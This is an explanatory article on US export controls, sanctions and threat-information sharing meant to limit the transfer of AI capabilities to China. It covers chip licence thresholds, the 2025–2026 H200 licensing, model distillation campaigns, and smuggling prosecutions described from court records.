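# Export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing against the transfer of AI capabilities, and how they are circumvented

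## What AI capability transfer is and which tools are used against it

AI capability transfer is the passing of an AI ability from the organisation that developed it to another actor. The ability might be writing software, finding security flaws or working through a scientific problem. It can be transferred as hardware, rented computing power, a file, or a long record of a model's answers. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to restrict such transfers to China, mainly through export controls, which forbid sending an item, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies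 can obtain for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, whether for military or civilian use. The firm says BIS has expanded the controls steadily, if "in fits and starts".

For some years the policy was almost entirely about chips, but it no longer is. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by querying them in bulk. In their joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the agencies call for AI companies, the government and allied countries to share information about the copying. How far any of these measures has slowed Chinese developers is disputed.

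### How a capability comes about, and the routes to it

To build a frontier model, a developer fills data centres with thousands of advanced chips, which here means AI processors fast enough to need a US export licence, and runs a training program on them. The program runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model in batches, and after each batch it slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Later rounds of training use worked examples and scored tasks to turn this text predictor into a system that can follow instructions or write a working program. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the model's answers, through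 a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's software sends queries.

An actor seeking the capability can start at any of these stages. The most direct way is to buy chips and train the model itself. The tool against this is the export licence. A seller needs a licence from BIS before it ships advanced chips to China, and BIS has changed which chips need one several times.

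A buyer who cannot get a licence may turn to smuggling, usually through diversion, in which somebody exports chips lawfully to one country and then moves them on to a user who has no licence for them. Prosecutors pursue the people involved, and BIS has tried to prevent diversion by requiring licences for exports to the countries the chips pass through. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS cited diversion risks in November 2026 when it extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

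A company in Shanghai can rent chips in a third country and train a model on them over a network connection, without importing any hardware. Rules about physical shipment are poorly suited to this remote access, so the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country on the US list of arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5), which includes China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

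Weights are more valuable to a recipient than chips because they let the recipient skip the training. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 BIS deleted the weights category from its control list. Apart from ordinary criminal law, closed weights are now protected from theft mainly by the developer's own security. Open weights have no such protection because they are published for anyone to download.

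AI capability can also be transferred through a model's answers. In distillation, a developer's competitor puts many questions to a model, keeps the replies, and trains its own model on them, which requires neither smuggled hardware nor a stolen file. The first barrier is the developer's own terms of service. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it offers no commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Barred users get around such limits through proxy services, which resell access through accounts held in other names. So far, the government has helped by sharing information about who is distilling models and how. Congress has considered going further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a bill, advanced by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026, that could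 lead to trade restrictions and financial sanctions against the companies responsible.

These routes also reinforce one another, so it is misleading to judge any single control in isolation. The think tank IAPS makes this point in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copied answers are useful only to someone with the chips to train on them, and renting chips abroad frees up scarce chips at home for other work. Its example is V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026. DeepSeek reportedly trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, and IAPS judges that it probably relied on distillation as well. Anthropic concludes that restricting chips also restricts distillation. The company is not a neutral source, since it has long supported export controls and competes with the firms it accuses, but the technical point doesn't depend on its word, because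 training on copied answers still requires chips.

### Distillation in a small example

Suppose a company wants a small model that is cheap to run and can solve school algebra problems. It writes 20,000 problems and sends each one to a large model, the teacher, asking it to show all its working. It discards the solutions whose final answer is wrong, then trains the small model, the student, on the remaining problems and their solutions.

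The rest is ordinary training. For each problem *x*, the program computes the probability the student assigns to each word of the teacher's solution, y₁, y₂ and so on, given the problem and the preceding words. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the student assigns the teacher's words a low probability and falls towards zero as it learns to predict them. After training on enough pairs, the student can solve problems that were not in the set, in roughly the way the teacher would. The company has paid for 20,000 queries and a modest training run, without ever seeing the teacher's weights.

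In this procedure, the teacher's working matters more than its final answer because it gives the student a method to imitate. In other variants, the teacher can produce new practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts, with the grades serving as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and score). Anthropic reported that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way.

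Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers. NSA, CISA and FBI also accept it as legitimate, as did the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in an April 2026 memorandum that, according to IAPS, recognised its role in building open-weight models. Some AI companies sell distillation as a service to customers who want a model of their own.

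American officials object to distillation campaigns, which are large-scale, coordinated efforts to query another company's model, against its terms, and collect training data. The mathematics is the same as in authorized distillation. The difference is whether the model's owner agreed, which can be determined only from contracts and accounts, not from the technique. The legal status of these campaigns is less settled than the official language of theft suggests. IAPS has asked Congress to pass a law treating companies found to have run them as having engaged in significant trade secret theft, which suggests that existing law does not plainly cover the matter. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai rejects the American framing more broadly. It describes the distillation charge as the start of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to US unease about China's progress,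 especially in open-source models.

### What each tool does and who runs it

A licence is permission for a particular export. The applicant tells BIS what it wants to send and to whom, and officials decide under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" it has a real chance. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions for these sales, published in the Federal Register, cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what the seller ships for use in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

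Most licence requirements depend on what the item is and where it is going, but an end-user rule depends on who will receive it. Under one that BIS introduced in November 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. A shipment to the Singapore office of a Shenzhen company therefore needs a licence, whatever the rule for Singapore. The November 2026 rule on data centres is similar, but it is an end-use rule, which depends on what the chips will be used for and on whose behalf.

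BIS applies the same idea to named organisations through the Entity List. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs*, the bureau first published the list in February 1997, and it can cover businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. A committee chaired by the Department of Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The test in BIS's regulations is fairly loose. It requires a reasonable belief that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Nobody may send a listed party the specified items without a licence, and almost all the usual exemptions no longer apply. BIS can also list an address, which helps when several front companies share one office. An entry restricts only what an organisation can receive, so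 it does not freeze the organisation's money, and Americans may still buy from it.

Blocking sanctions freeze a party's assets. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes how they work. Any property of the sanctioned party that is in the United States, or in the hands of a US person, stays in the owner's name, but nobody may move, sell or otherwise deal in it. US persons may not do business with the party at all without an exemption or a licence from OFAC. These restrictions also apply to any company in which blocked parties together own 50 per cent or more, even if the company is on no list. A foreign firm that gives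 a sanctioned party material support risks being sanctioned itself. For an AI developer, blocking sanctions would be far harsher than an Entity List entry. The developer could not pay an American cloud provider for anything, and Just Security notes that US firms with products built on its open-weight models would face hard legal questions.

Sharing threat information helps companies recognise attacks they could not have recognised alone, but it does not prohibit anything. Someone who spreads a campaign over three model providers and several cloud platforms may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, and the pattern appears only when the providers compare payment details, network addresses and the timing of queries. No single US body runs this work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) assigns the building of partnerships with "willing private-sector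 companies" to the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's new title), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, which acts through its AI Security Center. The stated purposes include protecting against malicious distillation and helping companies vet staff and secure data centres, so the partnerships also bear on the theft of model weights. Companies also share information with each other, but Just Security reports that antitrust concerns have limited this.

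### The argument for limiting diffusion

All of these tools burden American sellers and allied governments as well as their intended targets. The argument for using them anyway rests on three factual claims, which together imply that the controls can delay a rival, and on one judgement about what the delay is worth.

1. Frontier capability requires either a large number of advanced chips or access to somebody else's frontier model. BIS took this view in January 2025, when, in the summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it treated large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models. The main objection is that better methods can stand in for hardware. Those who make it often cite DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, a figure that NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

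2. The United States and its allies control the supply of both. They lead in advanced computing, and US rules also reach many chips that other countries make with American technology. Against this, control over a sale is not control over where the chip ends up, and allies do not always go along: partner governments as well as industry protested against the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025.

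3. A barred actor cannot quickly replace what it has lost. The objection is that Chinese developers are already close behind, and that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market in which to improve. IAPS cite a British government assessment that the leading Chinese open-weight models trail the US frontier by about eight months, and add that distillation has probably helped them.

4. The delay is worth its cost. Supporters want to keep the strongest capabilities out of Chinese military, intelligence and surveillance systems for as long as possible, and Anthropic adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. Even a short delay could matter if progress is fast: the same British assessment has frontier capabilities doubling every four months, so that eight months would amount to two doublings. Critics answer that the costs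 are certain and the benefit is not. Cloud providers have to screen customers and chip companies lose sales, while the country on the other side gains a stronger reason to stop depending on American technology at all.

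## The American licence rules for advanced AI chips, 2022 to 2026

A licence rule for chips needs a numerical limit to define which processors it covers. Since 2022, BIS has changed both the limit and the way it is measured, usually after Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, built a product for China just under the old limit.

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that met both of two conditions. The chip's speed, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The connection mattered because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, at 4,992 and 600 GB/s, and its successor, the H100, far exceeded them. Nvidia responded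 with the A800 and H800, which *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes as compliant alternatives for the Chinese market. Both kept the arithmetic speed of the originals but slowed the connection to 400 GB/s. This handicapped skilled developers only slightly. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3, the model behind the $5.6 million figure, on about 2,000 H800s.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023. The revised rule dropped the connection-speed test and judged chips on their computing performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. To make diversion harder, it also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. A new headquarters test required a licence for exports to Chinese companies' foreign offices as well. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023.

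### How BIS measures a chip

The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Neural networks consist almost entirely of these steps, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that advantage. If the formats still give different results, the highest one counts. BIS does not count the gain from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed.

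Nvidia's data sheet lists the main server version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. Multiplying the second figure by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor, with larger and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

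Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip is in the strictest class if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Buyers could have avoided this limit by wiring together many smaller chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. A less strict class, for which exporters could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence, covers other chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

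| Chip | 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The H20 narrowly fell outside both classes. Its TPP was 32 points below 2,400, so a version 1.5 per cent faster would have fallen into the lesser class. Its density stayed under 3.2 because Nvidia used the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as in the H100 but removed 85 per cent of the arithmetic speed.

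Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory, and the chip reads from memory faster than the H100 does. That speed often matters more than calculation speed when a model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new word. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and this omission became more important as developers turned to reinforcement learning, which needs enormous numbers of generated attempts.

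### The Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced the list of restricted countries with a worldwide scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. Macau, China and the other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Nearly all other countries were in the middle tier, and each could import chips totalling up to 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, unless a data-centre operator obtained a special authorisation. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that cap equalled just under 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards it.

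The scheme was meant to stop chips or computing power from reaching China through the middle tier, and to keep most of the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. After partner governments and industry protested, BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the scheme. It did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one important piece, the worldwide reach of the rule that subjects foreign-made chips to US licensing if they depend on American technology.

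For eighteen months, exporters had to work with a regulation that was legally in force but that BIS had promised not to enforce. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, held that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office has no power to make BIS enforce anything, so the decision mostly added to the confusion.

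The headquarters test raised a more practical problem. For the most strictly controlled chips, BIS had moved the test from its original place in the regulations into the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, it was unclear whether a seller could now ship H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

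In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the seller needed a licence because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS reasoned that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered this requirement, because it dated from November 2023.

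An exporter therefore has to check who owns the customer as well as where it is located. Exporting chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore company requires a licence if the Singapore company belongs to a group run from Shenzhen. According to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the test had also become stricter. The 2023 version applied only when the exporter knew that the chips were going to such a company. In the test's new place in the regulations, liability is strict, so BIS can penalise an exporter who did not know who the ultimate parent was. The Trump administration kept this stricter version, although it came from a rule the administration had disowned.

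Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of existing data centres who otherwise follow the regulations did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had, "until further notice". Hogan Lovells reads this as covering chips that had arrived without a valid licence. Normally, anyone who knowingly uses or services goods exported in breach of the rules also commits a violation, but the guidance suggests that BIS would not treat continued operation that way. BIS did not extend this tolerance to the exporters, whom it referred to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator" or say how long the tolerance would last.

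The test also left a large gap because it depends on who owns the company that receives the chips. It did not cover a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese tenants, a gap that the remote access rule addressed in November.

### Selling China the weaker chip

While BIS was tightening the rules on who counts as Chinese, the White House was deciding how good a chip it would let companies sell directly to China. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it now required one. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connection speed, two strengths that TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

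Three months later the government reversed itself and promised licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them hooked on American technology. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. The arrangement was odd because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging for licence applications. The government had still not published a regulation to implement it when Nvidia reported its results later that month.

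H20 sales produced very little revenue to share. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million.

In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* put the government's share at up to 25 per cent of the revenue. The charge is legally an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where Nvidia pays 25 per cent on them. Charging the tariff on import probably avoids the constitutional problem.

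### The conditions of January 2026

BIS's January 2026 rule allowed individual review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to include that chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit. According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States on the day of publication, which would rule out another model designed for China to fit the limits.

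To get individual review, the exporter has to certify a good deal:

- American customers come first. The exports must not delay any US order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- Volume is limited. The 50 per cent cap on sales to China works on accumulated TPP since the chip first went on sale, so a product that has sold well in the United States for years starts with a large allowance.
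- An independent laboratory in the United States checks every shipment against the specifications in the application. It may test a sample, which it must choose itself, and it can have no stake in the deal.
- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, and no such user will get remote access to them.
- The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter passes this to BIS, together with a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose parent companies are.
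- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test is the most reliable of these, since it takes place in the United States and the tester can measure the result. The exporter gets most of the information it certifies about the customer from the customer itself. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of this information by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

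The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its data centre in Indonesia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS is therefore more willing to license a chip for the company's use in China than for its operations abroad, where American officials might find inspections easier.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

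Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

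The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export control statute to release the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that the approvals covered 21 applications up to 11 May 2026, and gives figures by recipient. Sellers had applied to send 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its affiliates, and BIS allowed 75,000. BIS approved all 150,000 chips requested for Tencent, as well as 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

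All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list uses different criteria from the licensing rule's ban on military users, so being on it did not make the approvals unlawful. The approvals are still awkward for BIS, which says its policy keeps the chips out of military hands.

The 879,000 chips include AMD's as well as Nvidia's, and the committee's summary does not count the H200s separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Still, the figure gives an idea of how far policy had moved. If all the chips were H200s, they would have nearly eighteen times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import by the end of 2027.

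Chinese authorities controlled how many H200s entered the mainland, granting import licences case by case from August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that they required companies to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland. By November, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers those chips already delivered, and they need only Chinese approval to reach the companies that want them.

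Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is around 90,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of it as sales to China in that quarter. It is unclear who owns the stock. Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason.

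### The firm with the empty office

In November 2026 many outlets reported that a licensed Chinese firm, New Matrix, had an office that appeared to be vacant. The case bears on how well BIS knew the companies it approved. The story goes back to a single New York Times investigation published on 7 November, whose Turkish edition is titled *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). Some retellings say BIS approved sales to the firm for its own use. In the Times's account, as relayed by Times of AI in *NYT* (2026), New Matrix had approval to assemble H200s into servers, which would make it an intermediary supplying chips to other companies.

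New Matrix was 17 months old. At its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, the reporters found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. Chinese corporate records connected two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the paper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The Times had reported in September on another approved company, Maginfra, whose office also looked unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

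The reporting doesn't prove that chips were diverted. Young companies sometimes register at addresses they don't use, and the claim about a front is the opinion of two analysts. But the reporting does show that a visit to the registered address would have raised questions. Either nobody from BIS visited, or BIS was satisfied with the answers. BIS told the Times that it reviews every application carefully for national security risks. It also cited $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 newly hired enforcement officers, but these figures are evidence of how it pursues violations and reveal little about how it vets applicants.

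The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gives a possible explanation. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to a summary of the report in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). These accounts are anonymous, but they fit with Mast's complaint that some of the applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

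### The dispute over licensed sales

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to a Chinese chip such as Huawei's means reworking and retesting a lot of code. Supporters of the sales argue that as long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's second-best product, they will stay with CUDA, Huawei will lack customers, and the revenue will pay for American research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and lobbied for the H200 decision, has argued for "extremely selective" controls, saying that broad ones push other countries to build their own technology. Nvidia also dismisses concerns about military use. Its spokesman told the Times that it would make no sense for China's armed forces to depend on American chips.

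Opponents think selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would relieve a shortage there. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made the fullest case in a letter to Lutnick. It wrote that China is short of advanced chips because controls on manufacturing equipment and high-speed memory prevent its factories from making enough. It described Huawei's newest processor as a step backward from its predecessor, and cited a report that the Chinese government was rationing the output of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. If the committee is right,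 the United States would be supplying the one input that China could not get elsewhere.

The effect of H200 sales depends largely on whether each chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to the total supply. Lock-in requires replacement, with Alibaba, for example, buying from Nvidia instead of Huawei. But if Huawei's sales are limited by factory capacity rather than demand, it will sell every chip it makes anyway, and each H200 will add to China's total computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that domestic supply fell far short of demand, which favours the opponents' argument, at least for the next few years. The supporters' argument is stronger over a longer period, in which steady orders could help Huawei build better factories.

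Beijing's conduct is a problem for both sides. By holding back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, the government showed that it takes seriously the danger of dependence that supporters describe. That makes it unlikely to let the dependence develop, and a policy of keeping China dependent needs its cooperation. Opponents have to explain why, if China is so desperate for computing power, its government would leave 600,000 good chips in storage. One possible explanation is that it accepts a shortage now to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, and another is that its companies can rent the same chips abroad. Either way, Chinese policy was the main limit on licensed H200s in China during 2026, and Beijing could change that policy much faster than Washington could take back chips already in Hong Kong.

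### Congress

Many in Congress, including much of the president's own party, want a say in these sales. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement. The draft would require the government to notify Congress before licensing the sale to an adversary of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would then have 30 days to block the sale, under a procedure modelled on the one for foreign arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). The version the committee passed would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales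 After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

That lopsided vote has not produced a law. In June Mast tried again, submitting an amendment on chip exports to the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what reaches the House floor. In July Forkast still described the Overwatch Act as advancing while BIS went on issuing licences, and there is no sign of a floor vote since then. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December. BIS's January rule contains a milder version of that requirement, that exports must not delay US orders, but BIS can rewrite that condition whenever it likes.

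## Chip smuggling: the US prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that was sending H200s there without a licence. CyberScoop pointed out that prosecutors were arguing that China's access to these chips would fundamentally undermine national security. Smugglers still had a market under the new policy, because BIS would not license Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China. A Chinese company that wanted those had to rent them abroad or smuggle them in.

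### The route in the court records

US prosecutors brought at least six cases over AI chips and China between August 2025 and October 2026, and in most of them they describe much the same route. A company with no obvious link to China orders servers from an American manufacturer or reseller and signs papers saying they are for its own use or for a customer outside China. The servers go to Southeast Asia, where somebody repackages them and sends them on to China.

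| Case | Buyer on paper | False or misleading declaration | Route to China | Value | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Small local company | Freight forwarders named as recipients | Singapore, Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Tampa, November 2025 | Janford Realtor, supposedly an estate agency | Fake contracts and falsified paperwork | Malaysia, Thailand | $3.89 million in payments for 400 A100s and other chips | Four people charged |
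| Houston, December 2025 | Hao Global, a shell company | Goods labelled "adapter modules" | Shipped overseas, stops not specified | $160 million, including attempts | One person and the company pleaded guilty; two people charged |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Company in Southeast Asia | Buyer named itself as end user | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Three people charged, one a fugitive |
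| Thai orders, March 2026 | Two companies in Thailand | Servers certified as not bound for China | Thailand (planned) | $170 million for the first order, never completed | Three people charged |
| Earthmade, October 2026 | Californian reseller | Paperwork hid the true buyer | Kuala Lumpur | $300 million | One person charged |

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The accounts of the other cases come from charging documents, so they are allegations.

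Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged and roughly $974 million in chips and servers across the Tampa, Houston, Super Micro and Earthmade cases. The total combines amounts that aren't comparable, because the Houston figure includes chips that never left the country, the Tampa figure is money the group received, and the $510 million in the Super Micro case covers only a few weeks.

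That case is by far the biggest. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but the press has identified it as Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, which is not a defendant. The three accused were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; a general manager who ran sales operations from its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. Prosecutors say the three told executives of a Southeast Asian company what to order, that this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm then put the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly sent to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

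The servers had already left the warehouse when Super Micro's compliance team came to inspect them in August 2025. The defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, then reused some of them for a later Commerce Department inspection after moving serial number stickers onto them. An exporter's own checks are weaker when a senior executive is helping the buyer pass them. More worrying for BIS, the replicas could have fooled an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels.

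Ordinary checks worked better in the Thai case. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, one defendant ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, and paid more than $20 million towards the order. When he asked the seller to copy his two partners into an email about the compliance review, the seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied. The chip's manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. Neither that sale nor a second attempt to buy 500 servers through another Thai company went through. Investigators later obtained text messages in which one defendant told another not to mention China because it would draw the government's attention.

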